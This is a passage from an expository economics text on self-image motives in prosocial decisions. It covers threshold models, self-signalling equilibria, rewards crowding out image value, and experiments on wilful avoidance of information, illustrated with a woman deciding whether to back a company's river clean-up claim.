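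Suppose the woman starts at 0.5 and the checker reports negatively. Her belief falls to 0.4/(0.4 + 0.7), or 0.364, if p is 0.6, and to 0.1/(0.1 + 0.7), or 0.125, if p is 0.9. The second drop is larger because a negative report is much stronger evidence against the claim when the checker rarely misses a true one. She will still sign if her threshold is no higher than her new belief, which requires a self-image payoff of at least 0.27 in the first case and 0.75 in the second. With a payoff of 0.5, she would sign despite a negative report from the weaker checker, but not from the better one. The better checker would therefore change her decision 40 per cent of the time, which is how often it would report negatively.

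More generally, Desai and Liu state in the same proposition that the upper cutoff rises with p, so the always-back zone shrinks as the checker improves. The always-refuse zone shrinks too, because a confirmation also becomes stronger evidence. When s is 0.5, the range of starting beliefs at which she follows the checker grows from 0.14–0.37 to 0.10–0.70.

The remark may come from the result just before it, in which Desai and Liu show that the upper cutoff can fall more steeply with s when p is high. That result holds only where the cutoff is already below one half. It concerns how much s matters at a given accuracy and doesn't change the direction in which accuracy moves the cutoff.

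A better checker can have less influence in one sense. Suppose the woman would sign if there were no checker, and follows its report when there is one. Raising p from 0.8 to 0.9 then reduces how often the report stops her from signing, from 45 to 40 per cent of the time. This happens because the checker mistakenly gives fewer true claims a negative report, and it has nothing to do with self-image.

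By her own standards, she also can't be worse off with the better checker. Akkar (2025), in *The (Mis)use of Information in Decentralised Markets*, gives a test for comparing two sources that can each report only good or bad news. One is more informative if its good news and its bad news are both at least as strong as the other's. Raising p while q stays the same passes this test. *The Theorems of Dr. David Blackwell and Their Contributions to Artificial Intelligence* (2026) sets out Blackwell's theorem that anyone who updates by Bayes' rule weakly prefers the more informative source, whatever her starting belief and whatever losses she faces. A fixed self-image payoff is one more term in those losses. When s is 0.5 in the example, she expects a payoff of 0 from signing regardless of the weaker checker's report, and 0.1 from following the better checker's report.

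The word "weakly" is needed because a better source doesn't help her if she would ignore both. The result also applies to a person deciding alone. Akkar mainly finds that better information can make a market with several buyers less efficient, because each buyer has to worry about how many others have already turned the seller down. The company might also change what it announces once it knows that the checker has improved, which could make something like Desai and Liu's remark hold again for a different reason.

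### Errors to look for

The commonest mistake is probably to put s in the wrong units. In the formula (1−s)/2, s is a fraction of the loss from backing a false claim. Suppose a survey finds that people would pay £2 for the good feeling of having signed. Entering s = 2 gives a negative threshold, which would mean that they sign claims they know to be false. What is missing is how much they would pay to avoid having backed a sham. If that is £5, s is 0.4 and the threshold is 0.3. If it is £50, s is 0.04 and the threshold is 0.48, hardly different from one half. (Both calculations assume that they mind ignoring a true claim equally, which needs checking as well.)

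Djulbegovic and colleagues make a similar point about medicine, where researchers measure benefits and harms in deaths, life expectancy or money, and the form of the threshold equation depends on the measure. They also allow for a patient who weighs a harm from treatment differently from an equal harm from the disease, by multiplying the treatment harm by a relative value. Without an adjustment like this, two numbers in the same units may not be comparable.

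A change in self-image also has to be converted into a payoff before it can be used as s. In the earlier example, the woman's self-image was 0.42 higher after signing than after not signing. This is a difference between probabilities, so s is 0.42 multiplied by the gap between the two types, v_H − v_L, and by the self-image weight μ, then divided by F.

Dubé, Luo and Fang (2017), in *Self-Signaling and Prosocial Behavior*, combined a field experiment on cause marketing, using real purchases, with a model of consumers' choices. They found that people responded to the donations mainly because of what they call ego utility, and much less out of altruism. This is good evidence that ego utility can be large compared with altruism, but calculating a threshold also requires knowing how much those consumers would mind having supported a false claim.

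The other mistake is to count the payoff twice, once as belief and once as utility. Because K acts like a likelihood ratio, one can predict what the woman will do either by comparing her odds with 1/K or by multiplying her odds by K and comparing the result with 1. Multiplying her odds by K and then comparing them with 1/K overstates the effect. With s at 0.5, her odds of 1 to 2 would become 3 to 2, and comparing those with a threshold of 1 to 3 makes her look far more eager to sign than she is. This squares K, from 3 to 9, which is equivalent to raising the payoff from 0.5 to 0.8.

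Multiplying her odds by K, even once, is safe only for predicting her behaviour. Gradwohl and colleagues point out that a fixed expressive payoff affects people's choices exactly as a shift in their prior would, but doesn't change the probability that the claim is true. With s at 0.5, the woman with a belief of one third acts like someone with a belief of 0.6 and no self-image payoff. But if her belief is well calibrated, only a third of the claims she signs with a belief of one third will be true.

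Djulbegovic and colleagues describe a medical version of double counting. Doctors diagnose a recurrent blood clot by finding a new clot, which is also what the treatment is meant to prevent. If the new clot counts toward both the probability of disease and the harm the disease does, the two are no longer independent and the usual threshold formula doesn't apply. They therefore treat the underlying disease as certain and calculate a threshold for the risk of a new clot. This solution doesn't work for the river, where the truth of the claim is in doubt, but belief and payoff must still be separate.

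A lowered threshold can go together with wishful thinking about the company. Efferson and colleagues treat unequal stakes and distorted beliefs as separate mechanisms. In their experiment, making one error worse than the other changed what people chose, while a prime meant to distort how they read the evidence had no detectable effect. One failed prime doesn't show that motives never distort beliefs, but claiming that the woman has a distorted belief as well as a lowered threshold requires separate evidence, such as her answer when asked how likely she thinks it is that the company is paying.

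## Calculating the self-image payoff from what the choice reveals

To see where the size of the self-image payoff comes from, replace the fixed number s with what the woman would conclude about herself. Let E[v|1] be the type she would expect herself to be after signing, and E[v|0] the type she would expect after not signing. Then

s = μ(E[v|1] − E[v|0])

The self-image payoff, s, is positive only if caring people sign more often than uncaring ones. The formula (1−s)/2 sets the same threshold for everyone, so people would all make the same choice on the same evidence. Signing would then reveal nothing about whether they care, and s would be zero. A self-image payoff can therefore arise only if something in the decision matters more to people who care.

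### Two types and a donation

Bénabou and colleagues meet this requirement by multiplying the good a person expects to do by her type. Their payoff fits a donor best, so suppose the form asks the woman for a small donation towards the clean-up. With her belief b as the expected good and c as the cost of donating, the payoff is

U = (vb − c)a + μE[v|a]

Bénabou and colleagues make two assumptions about the numbers. One is that an uncaring woman never donates, even if she is certain of the claim and a donation would raise her self-image from the lowest type to the highest:

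v_L − c + μ(v_H − v_L) < 0

The other is that a caring woman who is certain of the claim would donate even if she thought that nobody else of either type would:

v_H − c + μ(v_H − v-bar) > 0

The last term is v_H − v-bar because, if neither type donates, declining tells the woman nothing and leaves her self-image at v-bar. A donation would raise it to v_H, since an uncaring woman would never make one. Setting the caring woman's gain from donating to zero gives the threshold

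b* = [c − μ(v_H − v-bar)]/v_H

If v_H = 1, v_L = 0, c = 0.6, μ = 0.4 and h = 0.5, then v-bar is 0.5. Both assumptions hold, since the left-hand sides are −0.2 and 0.6. Without the image term, a caring woman's threshold for donating would be a belief of 0.6. The self-image payoff is 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2, which lowers her threshold to 0.4. If she already thought it 90 per cent likely that she was the caring type, she would learn less from donating, so her payoff would be only 0.04 and her threshold 0.56.

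An earlier version, *Narratives, Imperatives and Moral Reasoning* (Bénabou, Falk and Tirole, 2019), also allows for weak self-control by dividing the cost c by a number β no larger than 1. If β is 0.8, the donation feels as if it costs 0.75, and the threshold rises from 0.4 to 0.55. A fairly mild lack of self-control thus cancels most of the effect of self-image in this example.

### What a caring person would do

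The threshold of 0.4 depends on the woman expecting caring people to decline. If she expects them to donate instead, declining would mark her as uncaring, so the gap in self-image is v_H − v_L = 1, the payoff is 0.4 and the threshold is 0.2.

When her belief is between 0.2 and 0.4, her expectation of what a caring person would do is self-fulfilling. A caring woman donates if she thinks a caring person would donate on such evidence, because declining would then be shameful. If she thinks a caring person would decline, declining doesn't hurt her self-image, so she declines. Her belief after the company's announcement is one third, which is in this range, so her evidence, her costs and the weight she puts on self-image don't settle what she does.

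In another equilibrium, a caring woman donates only some of the time. With these numbers, she donates with probability 2 − 0.4/(0.6−b), which is 0.67 at a belief of 0.3 and 0.4 at a belief of 0.35. She would donate less often as the evidence improved, which suggests that the equilibrium is unstable. If she expected caring people to donate even slightly more often, declining would look worse and she would always donate.

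Bénabou and colleagues select the equilibrium that is better for both types. At a belief of one third, that is the one where nobody donates. If only caring women donate, a caring woman gets 0.33 − 0.6 + 0.4 = 0.13 and an uncaring woman gets 0. If neither type donates, both keep a self-image worth 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2. Bénabou and colleagues add that their main comparative results would be the same if they selected the other equilibrium. The threshold should therefore still move in the same direction, but it would be 0.2 instead of 0.4.

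It is less clear whether people select the equilibrium that suits them. This assumption is easier to defend for self-image than for social image, because a woman judging herself in private doesn't need anyone else to agree on the standard. But her idea of a caring person comes partly from other people. Bénabou and Henkel point out that societies partly determine which beliefs about themselves people value, and that even notions of morality vary widely between societies. Someone brought up to give whenever there is a fair chance of doing good may be stuck with the threshold of 0.2, even though she would be happier with 0.4.

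The standard matters most to people who think well of themselves. The range with two equilibria has a width of μh(v_H − v_L)/v_H, which is 0.2 when h is 0.5. When h is 0.9, the range runs from 0.2 to 0.56, a width of 0.36. A woman who is nearly sure that she cares gains little by donating when caring people decline, but loses a lot by declining when they donate.

### Many degrees of caring

People care to different degrees, so Bénabou and Tirole let types vary continuously. Everyone whose type is above some cutoff v* takes part and the rest abstain, so the self-image payoff is μ times the average type of those who take part minus the average type of those who abstain. When the woman judges herself, the types are the degrees to which she might care, and their distribution describes how likely she thinks each one is.

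If types are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 and the cutoff is v*, those who take part average (1 + v*)/2 and those who abstain average v*/2. The difference is one half for any cutoff, so better evidence, a higher cost or a different standard would change who takes part but not the self-image payoff. In this case, the model with a fixed s is exact.

The same calculation gives s for the free signature. Let the loss from backing a sham be 1 for everyone, and let the loss from ignoring a real clean-up be v, uniformly distributed between 0 and 2. The average v is then 1 higher among those who sign than among those who don't, so if μ is 0.4, s is also 0.4. The woman signs if vb − (1−b) + s is at least zero, which means b must be at least (1−s)/(1+v). If she has the average v of 1, this threshold is (1−s)/2, or 0.3.

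| Belief | Signs if v is at least | Probability of signing | Expected type after signing | Expected type after refusing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.4 | 30% | 1.70 | 0.70 |
| 0.30 | 1.0 | 50% | 1.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.40 | 0.5 | 75% | 1.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.50 | 0.2 | 90% | 1.10 | 0.10 |

As Bénabou and colleagues observe in a note, a good deed is stronger evidence of caring when there is less reason to think it does any good. Signing suggests a type of 1.7 at a belief of 0.25, but only 1.1 at a belief of 0.5. With uniform types, this doesn't make doubtful claims more attractive to people who want to feel caring, because refusing a doubtful claim also does less harm to their self-image, which exactly cancels the extra credit for signing.

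Prelec and Bodner find something similar for Tom, a man tempted by a casual affair. He can't tell how much of the temptation comes from his lasting inclinations and how much from chemistry on this occasion, and each is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. The gap between his estimates of his lasting inclinations after indulging and after abstaining is one half when he almost always or almost never indulges. It falls to one third in between, because the sum of two uniform variables isn't uniform. Prelec and Bodner describe the gap as roughly constant, which is probably close enough for a rough estimate of a threshold.

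The result also depends on what the person wants to learn. Prelec and Bodner's other character, Harry, doesn't mind having the inclination but wants to predict that he will seldom act on it. When indulging is very rare, a lapse may reveal a strong inclination, but he can still expect future lapses to be rare. His payoff from abstaining therefore shrinks towards zero as either choice becomes almost certain. If the woman cared only about whether she would support good causes in future, her self-image would matter least when the evidence was very weak or very strong.

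### Honour and stigma

Bénabou and Tirole divide the difference in averages into two parts, honour and stigma. Honour is how far the average type of those who take part exceeds the overall average, and stigma is how far the average type of those who abstain falls below it. As more types take part, honour shrinks and stigma grows. If types are uniformly distributed, both change at the same rate, but with other distributions one changes faster.

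Suppose the woman thinks she is probably caring but may be one of the few people who are not. A density of 2v between 0 and 1 describes this belief. The difference in averages is then 2/[3(1 + v*)], which rises as the cutoff falls. If she instead thinks she is probably ordinary, with a small chance of being exceptionally caring, a density of 2(1−v) fits better and the difference is 2/[3(2 − v*)], which falls as the cutoff falls.

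| Cutoff v* | Difference in averages, few uncaring types | Uniform types | Few very caring types |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.61 |
| 0.5 | 0.44 | 0.50 | 0.44 |
| 0.1 | 0.61 | 0.50 | 0.35 |

Better evidence lowers the cutoff, so the payoff now depends on the evidence. With few uncaring types, a stronger case for the company makes refusal more shameful, which adds to the direct effect of the evidence. With few very caring types, a stronger case makes signing less of a distinction, which partly offsets the direct effect. Bénabou and Tirole cite Ian Jewitt's general result that the difference in averages rises with the cutoff if the density is decreasing, falls if it is increasing, and falls and then rises if it has a single peak.

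In the donation example, with c = 0.6 and μ = 0.4, raising the belief from 0.6 to 0.9 increases the payoff from 0.15 to 0.18 if there are few uncaring types and decreases it from 0.20 to 0.17 if there are few very caring types. A fixed payoff would miss these changes, but errors of this size seem tolerable compared with the uncertainty about μ.

Having many types also makes it less likely that two standards can coexist. Bénabou and Tirole show that the cutoff is unique for a broad class of distributions, including the ones above, if the weight on image is at most 1. In their model a good deed is worth v for certain. When it is worth vb, the relevant weight is μ/b, so the cutoff is unique if the belief b is at least μ (here 0.4). When the evidence is weaker, the river itself matters less to the woman's choice, and her idea of what a caring person would do can matter more.

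The payoff also depends on whether the act was clearly a choice. When the signature is free and the belief is 0.3, half of the types sign. Suppose the woman had an even chance of missing the announcement and won't later remember whether she saw it. Not having signed then suggests a type of 0.83 instead of 0.5, and the payoff falls from 0.4 to 0.27 if the cutoff stays the same. A form that signed people up automatically half the time would reduce the payoff by the same amount, but by reducing honour.

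Bénabou and Tirole find that ready excuses for not taking part weaken stigma and make multiple norms less likely, while participation that people can't avoid weakens honour and makes multiple norms more likely. They use this to contrast crime with heroism. Stigma is the main motive for avoiding crime, since few people admire someone for having no criminal record, so crime rates can vary widely between similar places. Heroic acts such as donating a kidney to a stranger should vary much less, because few people blame those who don't donate and the main motive is honour.

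### Rewards for signing

A reward such as the shopping voucher weakens the evidence that a donor cares, and in some cases removes it. Suppose that half of the caring women and half of the uncaring women value the voucher at 0.7, and the rest value it at zero. With the two-type numbers and a belief of 0.5, only caring women would donate without the voucher, so a donation would prove that a woman cares.

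With the voucher, everyone who wants it can gain by donating, since 0.7 exceeds the cost of 0.6. One possible outcome is that these are the only women who donate. Half of the donors care and half of the others care too, so the self-image payoff is zero. A caring woman who doesn't want a voucher is back to her threshold of 0.6 and declines. The voucher has replaced half of the caring donors with uncaring ones and raised no more money. (There is another equilibrium at the same belief, in which all caring women donate along with the uncaring ones who want the voucher. Participation rises to 75 per cent, but the payoff still falls, from 0.4 to 0.27.)

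For contributions that can be of any size, Bénabou and Tirole derive how much of the evidence survives. Let y be the reward per unit contributed, and suppose that the desire for money and the desire to do good are independent and normally distributed, with variances σ_y² and σ_a². The weight that a contribution deserves as evidence of caring is

1/(1 + y²σ_y²/σ_a²)

When the variances are equal, a reward of 1 halves this weight and a reward of 2 reduces it to a fifth. The reduction depends on how much people differ in their desire for the reward, so a gift that everyone values about equally lowers the weight less. Bénabou and Tirole suggest this is one reason charities hand out mugs and umbrellas.

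Small rewards can do disproportionate harm if people also dislike seeing themselves as greedy. When the reward just exceeds the cost of taking part, the act stops being a sacrifice and becomes something a selfish person would do for profit. Outside the laboratory, the reward has to cover people's time before the act becomes profitable, so the reward at which this harm occurs may be well above zero.

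Refusing the voucher might restore the meaning of the woman's donation, but it could also suggest that she cared mainly about appearances. Bénabou and Tirole show that for this reason there can be an equilibrium in which nobody turns down a reward. Accepting the voucher in secret wouldn't help her self-image, because she would know she had taken it.

### Face value and discounting

These calculations all assume the woman discounts for her own wish to look good. Prelec and Bodner distinguish four cases, according to whether a person has the self-image motive and whether she discounts for it or takes her acts at face value.

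For the free signature, at a belief of 0.4, a woman with no self-image motive would sign if v were at least 1.5, while a woman with the motive signs if v is at least 0.5. Whether the woman with the motive discounts determines which cutoff she uses to interpret her choice.

| Prelec and Bodner's name for the case | Has the motive | Discounts for it | Probability of signing | Expected type after signing, refusing | Average self-image afterwards |
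|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard economic model | no | no | 25% | 1.75, 0.75 | 1.0 |
| Normal self-deception | yes | no | 75% | 1.75, 0.75 | 1.5 |
| Rational self-signalling | yes | yes | 75% | 1.25, 0.25 | 1.0 |
| Paranoid self-scrutiny | no | yes | 25% | 1.25, 0.25 | 0.5 |

The average type is 1 in every row, so a woman who takes her signature at face value overestimates herself by half on average. The paranoid woman underestimates herself because she looks for an ulterior motive she doesn't have.

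With uniform types, the face-value woman and the clear-sighted one behave identically, since the difference between signing and refusing is 1 whichever cutoff they use. With other distributions, their behaviour differs. If there are few uncaring types, the face-value woman underestimates how many of her possible selves would sign, so refusing seems to reflect less badly on her and she has a weaker motive to sign than the clear-sighted woman. If there are few very caring types, her motive is stronger.

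Suppose the weight on self-image in the donation example is 0.8 instead of 0.4, so that proof of caring would be worth more than the donation costs. At a belief of 0.5, one third of uncaring women also donate in equilibrium, because a donation then suggests a type of 0.75 and the image benefit, 0.8 × 0.75, equals the cost of 0.6. Prelec and Bodner expect discounting to lead to escalation, since people who care have to do more to distinguish themselves from imitators. This is possible with a donation, which can be made larger, but not with a signature.

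Discounting is harder if the woman doesn't know how strong her self-image motive is. Bénabou and Tirole analyse this uncertainty and find that making good deeds more prominent or memorable eventually has sharply diminishing returns, because people increasingly attribute the deeds to the wish to look good. Once the effect is large, making an act eight times as memorable only doubles its image benefit.

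Bénabou and Henkel review evidence that people discount only partly. People with self-serving memories think more highly of their own intelligence, on average, and those who use fairly transparent excuses feel less responsible for selfish outcomes they caused. This evidence counts against the fully clear-sighted model, although neither finding measures how much credit people give themselves for a particular good deed.

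### Average self-image and welfare

A clear-sighted woman can't raise her self-image on average. In the row for rational self-signalling, she has a 75 per cent chance of ending up at 1.25 and a 25 per cent chance of ending up at 0.25, which averages to the 1 she started with. The same is true for anyone who updates by Bayes' rule, because their current self-image should already include any improvement they can predict.

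The motive still affects her behaviour because she compares the two conclusions when she chooses. Prelec and Bodner liken this to compulsive hand-washing. Washing doesn't convince the person that his hands are clean, but not washing would convince him that they are dirty.

If the value of self-image is also linear, the image term adds the same amount to her welfare on average, whichever types sign. Bénabou and Tirole therefore call the pursuit of esteem a zero-sum game. In the donation example with μ = 0.4 and a belief of 0.5, a caring woman pays 0.6 for an expected benefit of 0.5. Including self-image, she ends up with 0.3 and an uncaring woman with 0. If neither donated, neither would learn anything about her type, and each would have 0.2. Before she knows her type, the woman therefore expects to be worse off by 0.05, because the caring type gains less than the uncaring type loses.

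*Measuring the Welfare Effects of Shame and Pride*, by Butera, Metcalfe and colleagues, finds similarly unequal effects for social image. In its experiments on exercise and charity, public recognition encouraged good behaviour in every case, with significant gains for high performers and significant losses for low performers. Private self-image may work the same way, but the experiments did not test this because they made behaviour public.

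Linearity can fail in two ways, but only the second changes the average self-image payoff. First, the woman might value a very high type more than proportionally. We can then relabel the types by how much she values them, and the average is still constant. Second, she might dislike or enjoy uncertainty about herself. Suppose her self-image is worth the square root of h, the probability she gives to being caring. If h starts at 0.5, her self-image is worth 0.71 if she learns nothing, but only 0.5 on average if her choice reveals her type. If it were worth h² instead, revealing her type would raise the average from 0.25 to 0.5. Bénabou and Tirole add that the zero-sum result also requires the weight on image to be independent of type.

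A lower threshold can still be good for the river. Suppose that a genuine donation is worth 2 to everyone affected, counting the donor, and still costs 0.6, so it is worth making at any belief above 0.3. Self-image lowers a caring woman's threshold from 0.6 to 0.4, which is closer to 0.3. If the total benefit were only 1.2, the right threshold would be 0.5, and self-image would make her donate too readily.

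A government could therefore overshoot if it paid people the full value of their good deeds to others, because they already have an image motive. Bénabou and Tirole find that the best subsidy is always smaller than that value. In *Laws and Norms*, Bénabou and Tirole (2026) derive taxes and subsidies that correct for both the effects on others and the zero-sum part of image-seeking. The size of the correction depends on how many people already take part, so in that paper the best incentive can rise and then fall, or fall and then rise, as the cost of contributing changes.

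### Wanting to be hard to fool

The woman's pride in being hard to fool, so far a fixed payoff for refusing, can also depend on what her choice reveals. Bénabou and Henkel note that self-image covers competence as well as morality, and Bénabou and Tirole already include two traits, caring and greed, with a separate weight on each. Replacing greed with carefulness gives

s = μ × (difference in expected caring) + κ × (difference in probability of being careful)

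where κ is the weight on being a careful judge, and each difference compares signing with refusing.

In the first illustration of the free signature, signing raised the probability of being caring by 0.42 relative to refusing. Suppose she also starts with even odds of being careful, and that a careful person signs an unconfirmed claim 20 per cent of the time and a gullible one 60 per cent. Signing lowers the probability of being careful to 0.25 and refusing raises it to 0.67, a difference of −0.42. If the two types of caring are 1 apart and both weights are 0.6, the effects cancel and her threshold is one half. If κ is instead 1.2, s is −0.25 and her threshold rises to 0.625.

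Once the checker confirms the claim, the effect of signing on her self-image depends on which trait she fears having. If she fears being gullible, and gullible people sign almost anything, they might sign a confirmed claim 95 per cent of the time and careful people 90 per cent. Refusing would still make her look more careful, though the difference shrinks to −0.18. If she fears being bad at weighing evidence, she compares herself with someone who signs 60 per cent of the time whatever the checker reports. Signing a confirmed claim then raises the probability that she is careful to 0.6, and refusing lowers it to 0.2, so pride in her judgement now gives her a reason to sign. A model with a fixed reward for refusing would miss this reversal and could wrongly predict that she still refuses.

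There is little direct evidence for this motive. Bénabou and colleagues describe an experiment by Hillenbrand and Verrina in which arguments for giving increased donations but arguments against giving did not reduce the total. Hillenbrand and Verrina suggest that people may not have wanted to look easily influenced by justifications for selfishness. If so, the wish to seem hard to influence supported giving, but it would work against the claim of a company asking for trust.

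The motive should be stronger if the woman expects to find out whether the company was lying. If it was, her signature would be evidence of poor judgement, which adds to F, the loss from backing a false claim. Suppose s is 0.4 and M is 1. If the prospect of feeling foolish raises F from 1 to 1.5, her threshold rises from 0.3 to 0.44, and the announcement alone is no longer enough for her to sign.

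## When the decision-maker can avoid evidence or look for excuses

A free report can't make the woman worse off if her self-image payoff is fixed, but it can if her self-image depends on what she knew at the time. Suppose the company asks her for a donation and she declines. If she hasn't opened the checker's report, she can explain her refusal by her doubts about the company. If she has read that the company is telling the truth, she can't use that explanation and will conclude that she doesn't care much about the river. She may therefore prefer not to open the report.

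Jason Dana, Roberto Weber and Jason Kuang tested for this behaviour in a 2007 experiment, which Bénabou and Henkel describe. One player, the "dictator", chose between option A, which paid the dictator $6, and option B, which paid the dictator $5. There was an even chance that the two players' interests conflicted, in which case A gave the other player $1 and B gave $5. Otherwise these amounts were swapped, and A was better for both. When dictators knew that the players' interests conflicted, 74 per cent gave up the extra dollar and chose B. Other dictators didn't know which case they were in but could find out by clicking a button. Only 56 per cent clicked, and 87 per cent of those who didn't click chose A.

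Clicking is free, and anyone who would give up a dollar to help the other player has a reason to do it. The experiment was small, with 32 dictators choosing whether to click and 19 choosing with full information, but many researchers have since repeated it.

### A model of wilful ignorance

It is puzzling that ignorance protects the woman's self-image, since she knows that she chose not to look and that a caring person might well have looked. Grossman and van der Weele (2017), in *Self-Image and Willful Ignorance in Social Decisions*, show that it can work even if she draws every inference correctly. They set out the model in an earlier version, *Self-Image and Strategic Ignorance in Moral Dilemmas* (2013), where the payoff, in the notation used here, is

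U = a(vW − c) − kI + μE[v | what she knew and did]

W is the good that a donation does, which is w if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. I is 1 if she looks at the report and 0 if she doesn't, and k is the cost of looking. Unlike the checker's report, this one is always right. Types range from 0 to 1, and μ is smaller than c, so nobody donates for self-image alone. Some people may also be wholly selfish, caring about neither the river nor their self-image.

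In the equilibrium with ignorance, everyone whose type is above a cutoff v* looks at the report, and donates if the claim is true. Those below the cutoff neither look nor donate. The cutoff is

v* = (bc + k − μG)/(bw)

where G is how much looking raises the type she can expect to infer, averaged over what the report might contain.

Suppose types are uniformly distributed, almost no one is completely selfish, and looking at the evidence is free. Let w = 1, c = 0.6 and μ = 0.4, and let the decision-maker's belief in the claim be 0.8. Then G = 0.5 and the cutoff is 0.35. Her inference about herself depends on both what she knows and what she chooses.

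| What she knew and did | Type she infers |
|---|---|
| Didn't look, didn't donate | 0.175 |
| Looked, claim true, donated | 0.675 |
| Looked, claim false, didn't donate | 0.675 |
| Looked, claim true, didn't donate | 0 |

A woman whose type is 0.34, just below the cutoff, prefers not to know whether the claim is true. If she doesn't look, her self-image is worth 0.4 × 0.175 = 0.07. If she looks, there is a 20 per cent chance that the claim is false, and she keeps a good self-image, worth 0.27, without donating. There is an 80 per cent chance that it is true, in which case she would donate and get 0.34 − 0.6 + 0.27 = 0.01, slightly more than the 0 she would get by refusing. On average, looking is worth 0.062, which is less than the 0.07 she gets by not looking.

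She can truthfully tell herself that she would have donated if she had known. Someone with a type of 0.1 can't, but she benefits from making the same choice as people who can.

Ignorance survives in equilibrium only if the least caring people don't want to look either. A woman who values her self-image but doesn't care about the river at all would never donate. If she looked, she would be gambling that the claim was false, which would leave her looking as good as the people who care. When looking is free, she declines this gamble if

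E[v | didn't look, didn't donate] > (1 − b) × E[v | looked, claim false, didn't donate]

In the example, the left side is 0.175 and the right side is 0.135, so the condition holds. With these numbers it holds whenever her belief is above 0.75. (Grossman and van der Weele also need the cutoff to be below 1, so that somebody looks, which is easily met here.)

People therefore avoid reports on claims that they expect to be true. After the company's announcement, the woman believes there is a one-in-three chance that the claim is true. The report would then have a two-in-three chance of excusing her from donating, so she no longer avoids it.

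Dana and colleagues' experiment used even odds. If types are uniformly distributed and nobody is wholly selfish, the condition can't hold at even odds, whatever the cost of donating. It can hold if some selfish people look out of curiosity, because their presence makes looking and then declining to donate less flattering. For example, if a quarter of people are selfish and all of them look, ignorance persists at even odds when a donation costs 0.9.

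In another equilibrium, the woman doesn't stay ignorant. She regards not looking as worse than looking and then refusing, so she looks whenever it is easy. As with the standard for donating, the theory doesn't determine which equilibrium people will be in.

The model less easily explains why 44 per cent of Dana and colleagues' dictators stayed ignorant when only 26 per cent chose selfishly with full information. In the example, by contrast, 35 per cent don't look, while 40 per cent would refuse if everyone knew that the claim was true. Looking improves a woman's self-image as much as donating to a claim known to be true, but she has to pay only if the report confirms the claim. Grossman and van der Weele can reproduce the experimental pattern by adding selfish people who look, which reduces the credit for looking. This also requires a strong image motive and the right number of selfish people,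 so the pattern is weaker support for their model than the predictions they later tested.

### Testing the model

If people stay ignorant to avoid a revealing choice, fewer should do so once they have made that choice. Grossman and van der Weele repeated the hidden-payoff experiment in California and added a version in which dictators stated what they would do in each case and could find out on the same screen which case applied. In that version 26 per cent stayed ignorant, compared with 54 per cent in the original. People who cared only about who got how much should have looked more often in the original version, where the information could still help them choose.

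In their second experiment, in Frankfurt, 12 per cent of dictators paid when avoiding the information cost €0.50. The sample was small (95 per cent confidence interval: 4 to 28 per cent), but someone who cares only about payoffs would never pay to know less. The proportion who stayed ignorant was more than twice as high when looking cost €0.50 as when it was free.

Recipients in the Frankfurt experiment also rated how social various choices were. They thought worse of a dictator who took the larger sum knowing that it hurt the recipient than of one who took it after choosing not to find out. The model requires this ranking, although the ratings came from recipients rather than from dictators judging themselves. Of the eleven dictators who stayed ignorant when looking was free, three said they wanted to avoid a bad conscience and two said they wanted to avoid having to be nice.

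Marta Serra-Garcia and Nora Szech measured the demand for ignorance with an envelope that held either a $10 donation to charity or nothing. Subjects could open it before choosing between its contents and about $2.50 for themselves. Bénabou and Henkel report that slightly under half left it closed when opening was free. That share fell to about 30 per cent when leaving it closed cost $0.10, and rose to about 70 per cent when opening it cost $0.10. Ten cents is very little compared with a $10 donation, so many people's wish not to know seems weak.

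### Inattention, confusion and habit

Avoidance is well established. A 2023 meta-analysis by Linh Vu and colleagues covered 22 studies with 6,531 participants and found that 40 per cent avoided learning how their choices affected others. Neuroscience News' *Choosing Ignorance* adds that altruistic behaviour rose by 15.6 per cent when people learned the consequences. *Willful Ignorance in Social Decisions* (Grossman and Hua, 2025) collects ignorance rates from 14 of the published studies that used Dana and colleagues' game. The rates ranged from 16 to 73 per cent, with a median of 44. Across these studies, 1,492 of 3,332 participants stayed ignorant.

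It is much less clear how much of this avoidance protects anyone's self-image. Some people may not notice the button or may not understand what it does. Bénabou and Henkel cite a 2025 study by Lina Koppel and colleagues in which 22 per cent of subjects misunderstood important aspects of a simple dictator game.

Christine Exley and Judd Kessler (2023) designed a control for this. They changed the game only by giving a third person the money that would have gone to the dictator. A dictator in this version has no selfish choice to excuse, but is just as likely to be confused or inattentive. In the original game, 62 to 73 per cent of subjects didn't look. Avoidance was lower in the control but still common, and Exley and Kessler conclude that self-image accounts for 19 to 34 per cent of the avoidance in the original game.

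By that estimate, very roughly one person in eight to one in four avoids information to protect their self-image. Similar proportions, 12 per cent in Frankfurt and 30 per cent in the envelope experiment, gave up money to stay ignorant. The headline figure of 40 or 45 per cent doesn't measure the share of people with a self-image motive.

Other findings count against confusion as the whole explanation. Confused subjects should be as likely to ignore information about their own payoffs as about someone else's, but Bénabou and Henkel describe three experiments in which people avoided information about their own payoffs much less. Lauren Feiler found that some people who chose generously when they couldn't avoid the information still avoided it when they could. A wish to impress the experimenter doesn't seem necessary for avoidance either, since 53 per cent avoided the information in a replication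 by Tara Larson and Monica Capra in which even the experimenter couldn't trace the choices.

Small changes in how the choice is presented can greatly reduce avoidance of information. When Grossman made subjects choose actively between looking and not looking, avoidance fell well below its level in the original design, and when the information appeared unless they declined it, avoidance almost vanished. These results fit a self-image account if actively refusing to know is harder to explain away, but we would also expect them if many people keep whatever the default is. Grossman and van der Weele's timing experiment helps separate the two explanations, because ignorance was the default both before and after the choice, yet people were more willing to look afterwards.

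Grossman and Hua also report that a 2025 experiment by Grossman and colleagues substantially reduced ignorance by putting the decision to look and the decision about money on separate screens, but the same change had made almost no difference in Grossman's earlier work. Grossman and Hua list null results in Norwegian samples, donation settings and trust games, and describe unexplained effects from minor changes in wording. Tony Hua found that asking people about others' beliefs greatly reduced ignorance, but the reason is unclear.

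The results outside the standard game are also mixed. In a market experiment by Katharina Momsen and Markus Ohndorf, buyers didn't avoid free information about the harm their purchases did, but some avoided it when it cost as little as €0.02. Perhaps the charge gave them an excuse. Raphael Epperson and Andreas Gerster found that a significant fraction of people preferred not to receive free information about farming practices. In a 2025 study of meat-eaters by Bénédicte Droz and colleagues, the results varied with details of the design.

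### Who searches harder for an excuse

The woman may also go looking for reasons not to donate. Bénabou and colleagues suppose that she can search for a report, and that the harder she searches, the higher the probability x that she finds it. The report raises or lowers her belief. If it gives her a good enough reason to decline, it can serve as an excuse. She later remembers the excuse but not how hard she looked for it, so she has to judge herself as an outsider would.

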